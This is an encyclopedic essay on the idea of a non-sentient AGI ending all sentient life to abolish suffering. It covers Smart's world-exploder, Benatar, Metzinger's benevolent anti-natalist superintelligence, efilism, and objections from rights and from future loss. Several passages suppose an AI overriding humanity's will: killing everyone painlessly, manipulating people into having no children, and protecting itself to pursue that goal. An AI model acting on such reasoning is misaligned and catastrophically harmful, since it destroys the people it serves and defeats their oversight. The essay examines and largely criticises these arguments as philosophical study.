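# Using a non-sentient AGI to end suffering, and the objections to extinction as a way of reducing it

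## The question and where it comes from

Extinction-based suffering reduction is the proposal to reduce suffering by ending the existence of those who can suffer. In its recent form, the proposal gives this task to a machine. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, and a superintelligence would do it far better. If such a machine could pursue a goal without having experiences of its own, someone who cares above all about suffering might wonder whether it should bring all sentient life to a painless end. In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger named one version of the idea Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN). In his thought experiment, a benevolent superintelligence concludes that non-existence is best for future self-conscious beings. The underlying moral argument is much older, and in English it goes back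 to a 1950s dispute over some endnotes by Karl Popper.

### Sentience, suffering and how to count it

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, a quality philosophers call valence. Consciousness is a broader concept. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Thomas Nagel's idea that a system is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that system. A creature that saw colours but had no feelings about anything would be conscious but not sentient, so it could not suffer.

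Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. These views vary more than their critics tend to assume. *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) describes some that give happiness some weight but suffering more, and others that limit the duty to reduce suffering with rights protecting life and autonomy. One view it lists, from a 1979 dissertation by Ohlsson, forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when doing so would cause someone else's death, degradation or unbearable suffering.

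Negative utilitarianism, the strictest member of the family, holds that the only moral aim is to minimise suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defines an act as right on this view if and only if no other available act would result in a smaller sum of negative well-being. Classical utilitarianism, which he calls traditional, instead requires maximising the sum of positive well-being minus negative well-being.

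The two tests can give very different results. Suppose that every life contains ten units of happiness and half a unit of suffering, which would make it enviable. We can then compare a hundred such lives, two such lives, and none.

| Population | Happiness | Suffering | Classical score (happiness minus suffering; higher is better) | Negative score (suffering only; lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
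| 100 people | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 50 |
| 2 people | 20 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classical utilitarian prefers the hundred, while a negative utilitarian prefers the two and would rather have nobody than either. A view that counts both happiness and suffering, but multiplies suffering by a weight, agrees with the classical ranking if the weight is below twenty and reverses it if the weight is higher. So someone who isn't a negative utilitarian can still rank an empty world first if they weigh suffering heavily and think that lives contain a lot of it.

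Thomas Hurka, whom Knutsson and Vinding quote, gave an extreme case of this kind, in which the choice is between a world of billions of ecstatically happy people with one brief toothache among them and nothing at all. Negative utilitarianism implies that nothing at all would be better, which Hurka calls absurd. By the same standard, a world of any size in which nobody suffered would be as good as an empty one.

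### Popper's principle and Smart's ruler

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Karl Popper (1945) proposed replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with a more modest demand, the least amount of avoidable suffering for all, though he did not have extinction in mind. In his view, a person's suffering gives others a direct moral reason to help, but they have no comparable reason to make a contented person happier still. He rejected treating pain as negative pleasure on a single scale, and he denied that one person's pleasure could outweigh another's pain. When some suffering was unavoidable, such as hunger in a shortage, he wanted people to share it as equally as possible.

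Popper offered this principle as advice for governments. He suspected that rulers who set out to maximise happiness would drift into benevolent dictatorship. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects the principle to his wider opposition to utopian planning, the attempt to remake a whole society from a blueprint. He preferred small reforms, aimed at definite evils such as poverty or disease, which people could test and correct as they went. He listed the principle between tolerance and the fight against tyranny, and described it as "admittedly not the only one" of the fundamental principles of public policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits him with the label "negative utilitarianism", though the term does not appear in the notes where he sets out the principle.

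The label does appear in the reply that made the principle notorious, R. N. Smart's two-page article *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), published in the journal *Mind*. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying in the ordinary way, so using the weapon would prevent that suffering and cause none. Negative utilitarianism therefore implies that the ruler has a duty to use it. But almost anyone would call the act wicked, so something must be wrong with the theory. Smart admitted the example was fanciful, "though unfortunately much less so than it might have seemed in earlier times".

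Smart also saw that Popper could object that a "benevolent world-exploder", as Smart called his ruler, might well count as intolerant or tyrannical, and that Popper's other two principles would then condemn him. Smart replied that tyranny is bad largely because it leads to misery in the long run, and the explosion would leave no one to be miserable. He added that if the other principles don't depend on reducing suffering, anyone who takes the reduction of suffering seriously should override them.

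The second answer is weak against Popper himself, who never gave the reduction of suffering that kind of authority over the other two principles. Smart partly concedes this when he says that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper. The example does threaten the doctrine whose only aim is to reduce suffering, but it needs one more premise than Smart supplies. Under Knutsson's definition, the ruler must compare using the weapon with every other act open to him and count every being who can suffer, whereas Smart compares it only with leaving the weapon alone and counts only the people now alive.

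Knutsson traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it before Smart, in 1955, against his own view that no good can counterbalance certain evils. But philosophers cited Smart's English version for six decades, usually as a reason to prefer some other theory that judges acts by their results. Knutsson replies that those theories face objections at least as bad.

### A ruler that feels nothing

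Putting a machine in the ruler's place makes sense only if intelligence can exist without sentience, which seems possible in principle. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes consciousness as a matter of being and intelligence as a matter of doing. A system might solve hard problems in unfamiliar situations without any conscious experience, while a person in a drugged stupor may have vivid experience and solve nothing.

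*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that solves calculus problems better than most people, though few would call it conscious. But calculus is one narrow skill, and a machine charged with ending suffering would need nearly every skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* claims that a system could in principle model other minds and monitor its own reasoning without being sentient. *Artificial Persons* (2026) goes further, arguing that a non-sentient AI could in principle have the two "moral powers" that John Rawls ascribed to persons, a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue a conception of the good. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not claim that any present system clearly qualifies. If the argument is right, a machine could aim to end suffering, and reason carefully about that aim, without ever having suffered.

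Saying that a non-sentient AGI "wants" something need not imply that it has feelings. People attribute beliefs and desires to anything they can predict well by doing so, including thermostats. Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

The AGI in this proposal could be conscious without being sentient, because sentience also requires valenced states, which feel good or bad. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that showing a system lacks these states would rule out sentience without settling the harder question of whether it is conscious. It is unclear whether anyone could show this of a real AGI, since *From cacophony to hierarchy* allows that general intelligence and consciousness may turn out to need the same architecture. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) adds to the doubt, reporting that experts think today's systems are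 unlikely to be sentient but that several theories make sentient AI a realistic prospect in the near term.

Suppose that a non-sentient optimiser is possible, meaning a highly capable machine that pursues a goal and has no experiences of its own. Unlike Smart's ruler, who is human and dies with everyone else, the machine could remain afterwards to notice if the weapon had missed someone or if creatures that can suffer evolved again. A human guardian who stayed behind to watch could also suffer, so the job would never be complete. The machine could stay for as long as its hardware lasted without adding any suffering of its own.

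A non-sentient AGI would also not be afraid. A ruler might hesitate because he wants to live or cannot face what he is about to do. A machine need not have a survival instinct, though it might still have reason to protect itself to achieve its goal. A superintelligence might also act in places that no ruler could reach, which matters a great deal if the aim is to end suffering everywhere and permanently.

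Each of these features repairs a practical defect in Smart's story. That is why the machine makes his puzzle look like a plan.

### Two questions and two kinds of ending

Smart could simply stipulate that the weapon would work. Nobody can stipulate that about a machine that people would have to build. The debate over extinction and suffering often runs together two questions that this difference ought to keep apart:

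- **The hypothetical question.** Would an empty world be better than ours, if it came about painlessly and with certainty?
- **The practical question.** Should anyone try to bring an empty world about, given what people actually know and can control?

Teo Ajantaival, who writes about theories of value that count only the reduction of what is bad, draws this distinction between the hypothetical question and the practical one. He grants that, on such theories, pressing a button that instantly ended an imperfect world would give the best outcome if experience is all that matters and everything else is equal. But he argues that the theories do not imply that anyone should seek an empty world in practice, because the assumptions that favoured the button are wholly unrealistic. A person can therefore answer yes to the hypothetical question and no to the practical one without contradiction.

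In another endnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper observed that when someone does evil for the sake of a later good, the evil is usually more certain than the good because it comes sooner. He counted scepticism about one's own causal theories among "the most important moral duties", and he doubted that a so-called end is ever final. An extinction project is hard to justify on both counts, because it relies entirely on one causal theory and removes the people who might have found a mistake in it.

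The hypothetical question is also narrower than it looks, because ranking outcomes doesn't settle which acts are right. As Knutsson and Vinding point out, someone may believe that nothing in life has positive value and still hold that it is wrong to destroy anyone. Or they may think that destruction is bad for those destroyed, in which case it would be better for a world to end its suffering peacefully. Smart's ruler has his duty only under a theory that judges acts solely by the total suffering that results.

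A second ambiguity is what exactly would end. Smart first describes a weapon that destroys the human race, which would do nothing for the animals, but by the end of the article his world-exploder is the saviour of mankind "and for that matter of the animals too". Knutsson and Vinding write that billions of animals suffer severely in factory farms and slaughterhouses, and that many more suffer in the wild. If only humans disappeared, nobody would be left to run the farms, but life in the wild would continue.

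"Extinction" can mean the end of humanity or the end of all sentient life, and an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the other. An argument from the total amount of suffering has to cover every being that can suffer, including any that evolve later or live elsewhere. An argument about the harms that humans do to each other or to animals might support only human extinction.

Most of the suffering at stake may not have happened yet. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. If s-risks account for most expected suffering, a proposal's effect on them could matter more than how quickly it ends present suffering.

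There are three main positions on these questions. Advocates of extinction-based suffering reduction hold that a non-sentient machine should end sentient life if it could do so painlessly and permanently, because nothing less would end all suffering. Moral opponents hold that this would be wrong even if it worked, because of what it would do to those who want to go on living. Many suffering reducers, including some who would accept an empty world in the thought experiment, want to keep their influence over the future to help prevent s-risks, instead of risking the future on a single irreversible act.

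## The case for letting a machine end suffering

Someone who values happiness, friendship and knowledge for their own sake, and so rejects negative utilitarianism, can still end up in favour of the machine. The case for it at its strongest has five premises:

1. Some suffering is so severe that no amount of happiness for others outweighs it. (Moral)
2. Sentient life will go on producing suffering of this kind for as long as it lasts. (Empirical)
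3. Those who never come into existence miss out on nothing. (Moral)
4. People cannot or will not bring sentient life to an end by themselves. (Empirical)
5. A non-sentient machine could do it painlessly, completely and permanently, and would not suffer in the process. (Empirical)

Premises 1 and 3 support the same ranking for different reasons, so an advocate who gives up one can still rely on the other. If premise 1 is true, the happiness missing from an empty world may be a real loss, but never one large enough to change the ranking. If premise 3 is true, the missing happiness of future beings isn't a loss to anyone, so even moderate suffering would be enough to justify the ranking.

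Premise 3 doesn't cover those already alive, who would lose whatever good their lives still held. Premise 1 can override that loss when we rank outcomes, but ranking an outcome higher doesn't make it permissible to kill to bring it about. So the advocate needs a sixth premise, also a moral one, that preventing the worst suffering justifies killing beings who want to go on living. The arguments below for premises 1 and 3 don't establish it.

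### An hour that nothing outweighs

The philosopher Roger Crisp carefully defends premise 1 in *Pessimism about the Future*. He imagines an asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and stop it from evolving again. Optimists think the collision would be bad overall, agnostics think it is too hard to say, and pessimists think it would be good. A pessimist could point to the billions of hours of agony still to come. But people judge such large numbers badly, so Crisp considers a single hour of severe torture, including the terror, humiliation and despair as well as the physical pain. He finds the claim that no amount of pleasure could counterbalance that hour as reasonable as the claim that some amount could. Adding knowledge, friendship or great art to the pleasure doesn't change his view.

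One objection starts from a series of hours of pain, running from a sore hangnail to torture, each very slightly worse than the one before. If enough happiness can outweigh the hangnail but no amount can outweigh the torture, then somewhere in the series a tiny increase in pain must turn an hour that happiness can outweigh into one that it can't. Crisp replies that pain becomes agony at some point in the series, and that we can recognise agony without knowing exactly where it starts, just as we can recognise a bald man without knowing which lost hair made him bald. This helps with the question of where the line falls, but does little to explain why crossing it should matter so much.

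Another objection is that the 3,600 seconds of the hour of torture could be spread, one at a time, across an enormously long and happy life. Choosing death over that life looks like a mistake, even though it contains the same seconds of pain. Crisp's better reply is that the seconds are not quite the same, because dread of the next few minutes is part of what makes torture so bad, and we can only grasp how bad it is by imagining a whole stretch of it.

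Crisp also questions whether most philosophers are in a position to judge, since few have been tortured. He suggests that people who have been may be more likely to agree that nothing outweighs it, though he has no survey evidence for this and accepts that some survivors would disagree. Even survivors may underrate it, since people remember pain poorly. The writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour, reported in 1844 that once an attack had passed she could not recall the sensation at all.

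But the same reasoning could favour extraordinary joys that few people have known. Crisp allows that an optimist might reasonably believe in an experience so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering, though he finds this less plausible. He argues only that pessimism is no less reasonable than its rivals, not that it is true. A premise that is only as reasonable as its denial is weak support for using the machine, because nobody could undo the result.

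### A proof that starts from ordinary judgements

A reader who isn't drawn to Crisp's conclusion might still accept judgements that lead to a very similar one. In *The weight of suffering*, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) gives a short proof that compares whole populations by the welfare of the lives in them, counting a life as bad if it is not worth living. He assumes that any two populations can be compared, that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better.

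To these he adds two claims that many people would accept:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of mildly bad lives, meaning lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
- However many happy lives we add to the world, the addition makes things worse if enough mildly bad lives come with them.

If one tortured life were no worse than some number k of mildly bad lives, then two tortured lives would be no worse than 2k mildly bad ones, three would be no worse than 3k, and so on. But under the first claim, this must fail once there are enough tortured lives. So a single tortured life is worse than any number of mildly bad ones.

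Now let X be the existing population and Y any number of wonderful new lives. The second claim says that for some number n, adding Y together with n mildly bad lives makes the world worse. Replacing those n lives with one tortured life makes it worse again. With ">" for "is better than":

X > X + Y + nL > X + Y + T

According to the view Mogensen calls lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, it is better to add nobody than to add any number of wonderful lives along with one tortured life. Some future life will almost certainly be bad enough to fall below the threshold, so it seems to follow that it would be better if nobody ever came into existence again.

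Mogensen sets out this argument without endorsing it and gives two reasons why extinction need not follow. First, the threshold could be so low that we can't be confident anyone will ever live such a life. Second, the view only ranks populations, so there may be other reasons to preserve humanity.

Anyone who still dislikes the result has to reject one of the steps, and each rejection has a drawback. Giving up the assumption that we can always compare populations only weakens the conclusion: it then takes some larger number of tortured lives to outweigh all the happy ones. That number might be ten billion, which is far smaller than the 10^28 future people in an estimate Mogensen cites. Rejecting the first claim most naturally means accepting that enough mildly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. Rejecting the second means accepting that some lives are so good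 that they justify any number of mildly bad ones.

The last option matters a great deal for animals. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants, and of a million offspring from a single cod, nearly all of which die young. If these short lives are slightly worse than nothing, the second claim implies that their number could outweigh all human happiness. Someone who rejects that claim can say that the best human lives justify these bad ones. The animals are weaker evidence for premise 2 than their numbers suggest, because many die so young that they may be barely conscious, which would make their lives bad but not tortured. The illness, accidents and cruelty that Crisp describes are stronger evidence for it.

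Mogensen also questions a common reason for accepting premise 1. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and some citizens leave when they learn this. Readers who sympathise with them may think that no happiness could outweigh the child's suffering. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong that the city does to the child. He imagines instead that she lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness does not depend on her suffering, but would be lost if she were rescued. In that case, he no longer feels that the happiness must be given up. If he is right, premise 1 draws some of its appeal from the conviction that nobody may sacrifice an innocent person to benefit others, which is hard to reconcile with premise 6.

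### Benatar's four cells

David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, gives the best-known defence of Premise 3. He is a leading proponent of antinatalism, the view that bringing sentient beings into existence is wrong or bad. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar restates his central argument and replies to critics. He compares a scenario in which a person, X, exists with one in which X never exists.

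| | Scenario A: X exists | Scenario B: X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | 1. Present: bad | 3. Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys the absence |
| **Pleasure** | 2. Present: good | 4. Absent: not bad, because nobody goes without |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing with regard to pain. Pleasure is good for a person who exists, but it gives existing no advantage over never existing, because if the person never exists there is nobody to miss it. Never existing is therefore better in one respect and worse in neither, and Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. The amount of pleasure makes no difference to this argument, and he has accepted that the conclusion holds even for a life of bliss containing a single pinprick.

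His main reason for filling in the cells this way is that it explains four judgements that many people already make:

- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is odd to have a child for that child's benefit, but not odd to avoid having one because it would suffer.
- We can regret creating a suffering child for the child's sake, but we can't regret, for the sake of a child who never existed, that we failed to create a happy one.
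- We feel sad about people suffering far away, but not about the happy people missing from an uninhabited island.

Critics offer other explanations. Thaddeus Metz suggests that starting a life is permissible if and only if the life would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this merely restates the first judgement. Rivka Weinberg argues that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. A miserable child would exist to complain, whereas a happy child whom nobody created would not. Benatar objects that she considers only what happens when someone breaks the supposed duty. If parents obey the duty not to create a miserable child, nobody exists to benefit from their obedience. But asking who could complain about a broken duty is hardly arbitrary, and Weinberg's explanation of the first judgement doesn't require an absent pleasure to be neutral.

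The disagreement is about the fourth cell. Benatar calls the absence of pain "good" in the sense that it is better than the presence of pain, judged by the interests of the person who exists in scenario A. By that standard, the pleasure in scenario A is also better for that person than its absence. The table is asymmetric because Benatar applies the standard to pain but not to pleasure, and he relies on the four everyday judgements to justify the difference. Someone who explains those judgements another way can fill in the fourth cell differently.

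Even if Benatar's asymmetry argument succeeds, it supports only part of the case for the machine. It gives a reason to have no more children, but it doesn't support killing anyone. Benatar holds that those who already exist usually have an interest in continuing to exist, so death can harm them.

### Metzinger's benevolent machine

Antinatalists generally hope to persuade people to stop having children. Premise 4 says that persuasion will fail, and Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, offers an explanation of why it might. His thought experiment goes as follows:

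1. A superintelligence exists that knows far more than humanity does, and people recognise it as an authority on ethics. It is benevolent and fully respects the values they gave it.
2. It discovers that suffering and frustrated desires fill more of the lives of sentient beings than those beings could ever find out for themselves. Biological creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance.
3. It sees that suffering is more than happiness with a minus sign. Suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. People dimly register this when they feel that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier.
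4. It infers that people already value reducing suffering above increasing happiness, without being aware of it, and decides that it should minimise suffering.
5. It knows that nothing can suffer from its own non-existence.
6. It concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and it "decides to act benevolently".

Metzinger never specifies what the machine then does. He notes that antinatalists generally don't call for killing, and near the end he imagines the machine gently trying to persuade people to end biological life peacefully. The scenario therefore supports premise 3 much more directly than premise 6.

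Metzinger argues that people would refuse to listen because of "existence bias", the tendency to do almost anything to prolong one's own existence, even against reason. Evolution built this drive into our nervous systems, and he links it to what the Buddha called the craving for existence. A rational superintelligence would not have this bias and could end its own existence if it saw good reason to. Metzinger predicts that humanity would immediately declare war on such a machine.

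Existence bias is psychologically plausible, but it is weaker evidence that life isn't worth continuing than an advocate might hope. Evolution also gave us our aversion to pain, and we don't conclude from this that pain isn't bad. Metzinger could answer that we feel the badness of pain directly, while wishful thinking can distort our judgement that our lives are worth continuing. That distinction is fair, but people also feel joy directly. And if every report that life is good counts as a symptom of the bias, nothing people say about their lives could count against the theory.

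Premise 4 is also awkward. If people refuse to end sentient life, only the machine can do it, but their refusal is the clearest sign that they want to live.

Metzinger is more cautious than some of his readers. He offers the scenario as a tool for thinking about the ethics of artificial intelligence, not as a prediction, and gives it no probability. He also says that the empirical premise in step 2, that suffering predominates in ways hidden from us, "might be false", or that people might be able to make it false. Meditation, new drugs or brain technology might make human lives truly worth living. In his Scenario 2, the superintelligence helps people change how their brains work, so that their lives have a positive balance or escape the opposition of pleasure and pain altogether.

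Scenario 2 is a serious rival to extinction because it would deal with human suffering and leave humans alive. Metzinger objects that it would not help wild animals. Even if all 7.3 billion people became "vegan Buddhas", he writes, they would live among countless suffering creatures that even a superintelligence probably could not liberate. But premise 5 assumes a machine that can reach every one of those creatures and painlessly kill it. An advocate of extinction has to explain why such a powerful machine could not make their lives bearable instead.

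### If the machine has never suffered

Metzinger doesn't say whether his superintelligence is sentient. He calls it compassionate, suggests that compassion may be a very high form of intelligence, and wonders whether the machine has already solved the problem of suffering for itself. The proposal in premise 5, however, requires a machine that feels nothing.

Requiring the machine to be non-sentient removes the risk that it would suffer, perhaps in many copies. Metzinger has long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness because of that risk. A sentient superintelligence that accepted the argument would also have to consider whether its own existence was worth continuing, while a non-sentient one could stay on guard in case sentient life returned. Human guardians who wanted to stop all births would have to keep having children, because they would need successors for as long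 as there was any chance of sentient life evolving again.

But a machine that feels nothing loses some of its claim to moral authority. Crisp argues that people who have been tortured are best placed to judge how bad torture is. By that standard, a machine that has never felt anything is the worst placed. It could study every report sufferers have given, and it might predict their behaviour perfectly, but it would depend on those reports to know how suffering feels. If existence bias distorts what people say about their lives, the machine would have to correct their testimony with no experience of its own to check the result against.

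"Benevolent" would also mean something different for a non-sentient machine. It would describe the machine's goal and actions, with no fellow feeling behind them. That need not make its actions worse, but it makes the choice of goal more important. Metzinger's superintelligence starts with ordinary human values and reaches its conclusion through what it learns. If people instead build a machine whose goal is to end sentient life, its agreement with them is no evidence that they are right.

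### What the builders meant by "ethics"

Metzinger's version may have this problem too, even though nobody tells his superintelligence to favour non-existence. Lukas Gloor argues in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* that the machine's builders would already have settled much of the answer. Gloor was writing on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that works on reducing s-risks. He suspects that there is no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics. Before the machine could start its enquiry, its builders would have to decide what they meant by "ethics" or "altruism", words that people use loosely and in different ways.

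Letting the machine learn from examples doesn't avoid the choice, because someone has to pick and label the examples. The builders also have to decide which human preferences count. If the machine infers what people want from what they do, it will infer from their clinging to life that they value it, and could never conclude that they suffer from existence bias. If it instead infers what people would want with better information and more consistent values, it might find such a bias. But people's values conflict and can be made consistent in many ways. Gloor concludes that the thought experiment is underdetermined, meaning that the description of the machine doesn't settle what the machine would conclude.

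He proposes a test in which people might accept a surprising conclusion if the machine could eventually persuade them, by argument alone and without trickery, that this was what they cared about on reflection. If it couldn't, they would have to choose between trusting how they had set up the machine and trusting their conviction that the outcome was unacceptable. A critic could then say that the machine had worked out only one interpretation of human values, which its builders had imposed on everyone else.

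Gloor thinks there are many reasons to give suffering priority and finds substantial merit in Metzinger's idea of existence bias. But he thinks a view concerned only with suffering and happiness misses people's life goals and the things that give their lives meaning, which he considers very important.

Metzinger could reply that his scenario only has to be conceivable, and Gloor grants that it is if the builders choose suitable instructions. Metzinger doesn't claim that the machine discovers moral facts, only that it looks for the best way to make our intuitions consistent. He could also say that builders who tell a machine to treat the wish to live as beyond question decide the matter in advance, just as much as builders who tell it to treat that wish as a bias. Gloor more or less accepts this, since he ends up asking whether we would veto such an outcome from the start or leave it open.

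Metzinger might also reject the test of persuasion because, if existence bias is real, people would refuse to be convinced even when the machine was right. But they would also refuse if it was wrong, so we can't tell from their refusal whether the machine is right. His best reply would be that many different ways of setting up the machine would lead to the same conclusion. That would be impressive, but nothing in his essay shows it, and Gloor's contrast between what people do and what they might want on reflection suggests that the results would vary.

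These answers successfully defend the thought experiment, but they help much less with building the machine. A builder would have to choose one set of instructions and justify it to people who would have chosen another.

### Efilism and the red button

Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, holds that all sentient life should end, by force if necessary. It spread through the online videos of a man known as Inmendham. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, a hostile opinion essay, describes it as a combination of antinatalism and "pro-mortalism", the view that death can be justified because it spares people future suffering. The essay's figure of perhaps a few hundred efilists is a guess.

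Efilists often discuss a "big red button" that would erase all sentient life at once, and say they would press it without hesitation. The button is Smart's weapon with animals included from the start, so the thought experiment assumes premise 5 and tests only the moral premises.

In 2025 a man attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called it an intentional act of terrorism and linked it to antinatalist beliefs. Truthdig more specifically calls him an efilist, and adds that most antinatalists, including Benatar, explicitly reject violence. The five premises don't support such an attack, because they describe an ending that is painless, complete and permanent. An attack by one person injures and frightens people and leaves the causes of suffering in place.

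Antinatalists disagree about how far their view extends. *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* (2024) says that anyone who wants no births at all must decide whether this applies to humans, all sentient beings or even all organic life, and then justify the resulting extinction. Patricia MacCormack, who wrote *The Ahuman Manifesto*, wants humans to stop reproducing so that other animals can flourish without them. She considers it hubris to end animal life too. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, has made the same complaint about efilism.

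Benatar includes animals in his argument but has accused efilists of hubris, since nothing in the human record suggests that we are good at reducing suffering. He has said that whether antinatalism applies to wild animals depends on how it is defined. If it means that creating sentient beings is wrong, it doesn't usually apply to wild animals, because they are not moral agents and can't do wrong by breeding. If it means that coming into existence is bad, then their births are bad too, and there is some reason to prevent them unless there are stronger reasons not to interfere. Someone who accepts the second definition is closer to the efilists' goal but still far from sharing their readiness to use force.

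The Finnish philosopher Matti Häyry describes Benatar's position as "bipolar" pessimism, because it treats both life and death as bad. He thinks the position is coherent for humans, but that Benatar's own caveats keep it from being the radical view about all sentient life that it seems to be. Häyry would like to see humanity die out, but only by free and informed choice. He opposes interfering with the reproduction of wild animals until people know much more about the effects.

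Häyry used a case about a guinea pig called Marzipan to test the boundary between preventing lives and ending them. Marzipan's owner, the last human alive, is dying. Marzipan, the last of her kind, is healthy and can expect some more good time, but with no one to care for her she will eventually be miserable. Häyry asked whether the owner should painlessly end her life first, and expected Benatar to say yes. Benatar replied that this would be right if Marzipan were already suffering unspeakably, but that the normal life still ahead of her made the case harder. He also denied that the question had anything distinctively to do with antinatalism, because Marzipan already exists and has an interest in going on living.

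## The view that ending life would be wrong even if it ended suffering

Some eight billion people have an interest in continuing to live, as guinea pigs do, but most people also have plans for the future. An AGI that ended all sentient life would override all of these interests. Many people would therefore object to it even if it caused no pain and ensured that suffering never returned. Some would object to what it did to the people now alive, and others to how much would be missing from the world afterwards.

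### What the machine would do to the living

Killing people without their consent violates their rights, even if it is painless. A woman who dies in her sleep, suspecting nothing, avoids fear and pain but still loses the years in which she could have finished her book and seen her daughter grow up.

Followers of Epicurus deny that a person killed painlessly loses anything, because once she is dead there is nobody left to suffer the loss. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that this dispute affects how we should judge an instant and painless extinction. But the Epicurean reasoning applies equally to the painless murder of one friendless person, which hardly anyone would excuse. Even an Epicurean can object that the victim did not consent. A person can be wronged without being harmed, as when a stranger lets himself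 into her house every day while she is out and leaves everything as he found it.

An advocate of the machine could reply that an empty world contains no violations of rights. Torres cites 440,000 murders a year. At that rate, murderers would need about 18,000 years to kill eight billion people, and humanity could easily last longer than that. So anyone who wants only to minimize violations has a reason to use the machine. Rights rule out the machine only if they limit what anyone may do to a person, even to prevent more violations elsewhere. Most people already think of rights this way. They don't want a surgeon to kill one patient to save five others with her organs, though they agree that five deaths are worse than one.

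A machine that only prevented births would not shorten anyone's life, but it would interfere with people's bodies without their consent and defeat the plans of everyone who hoped for children. It would probably also cause suffering. Torres describes a tradition of writers, going back to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, who thought the end of humanity would bring a special kind of misery to those who lived through it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value if they knew nobody would come after them. Benatar thinks the last generation might be so badly off that creating a few more people to phase humanity out slowly could be justifiable.

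Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the objection from consent rules out using the machine but does not imply that humanity has to continue. The theory holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Torres quotes, applies this theory to extinction and concludes that it would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive.

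### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates Going Extinct, which is the process or event, from Being Extinct, which is the condition that follows, much as we might separate dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. They disagree about whether being extinct matters as well:

- **Equivalence views:** being extinct adds nothing, so extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about.
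- **Further-loss views:** being extinct is a loss of its own, and perhaps by far the greater one.
- **Pro-extinctionist views:** being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

Most pro-extinctionists oppose killing. Benatar accepts what he calls a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but not a "killing-extinction". Torres applies the three positions to several ways a superintelligence might end humanity.

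| | It persuades everyone to have no children | It kills everyone instantly and painlessly | It kills everyone violently |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equivalence** | Not bad | Very bad, if death harms those who die | As bad as any catastrophe could be |
| **Further-loss** | Very bad, because of what never happens | Very bad, even if death harms nobody | Worse still |
| **Pro-extinctionist** | Good | For most, wrong to do, though the result is better than what came before | For most, a horror followed by an improvement |

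Two people who both condemn the machine may therefore disagree about a case where everybody freely chooses to have no children. One would have no complaint, while the other would call that choice a disaster.

In the persuasion scenario, Torres first gives the superintelligence a "superpower" of social manipulation, then has it win people over with good philosophical arguments. Only honest persuasion could produce meaningful consent, but people facing a mind far cleverer than their own might be unable to tell a good argument from an irresistible bad one.

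Torres leans towards an equivalence view, with some sympathy for the alternatives, but still regards preventing such a catastrophe as very important. Equivalence theorists think eight billion deaths would be bad enough even without counting the loss of future generations.

### What would be missing

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction involves a loss beyond the deaths themselves. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. The first war already causes most of the deaths, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents everything later generations would have done and enjoyed. Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. Writers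 who expect people to settle space and run conscious minds on computers estimate 10^58 or more future lives. For someone who thinks that each good life makes the world better, the deaths of eight billion people are a tiny loss compared with the loss of those future lives. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong in celibacy, but he concluded from this view that it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children.

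People might regret losing things other than happiness. Torres lists art, friendship, jokes and the only creatures we know of that can act for moral reasons. *Unfinished Business* develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction any time soon would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. A project can matter even if completing it makes nobody much happier. One example in Torres's survey is a complete scientific theory of the universe.

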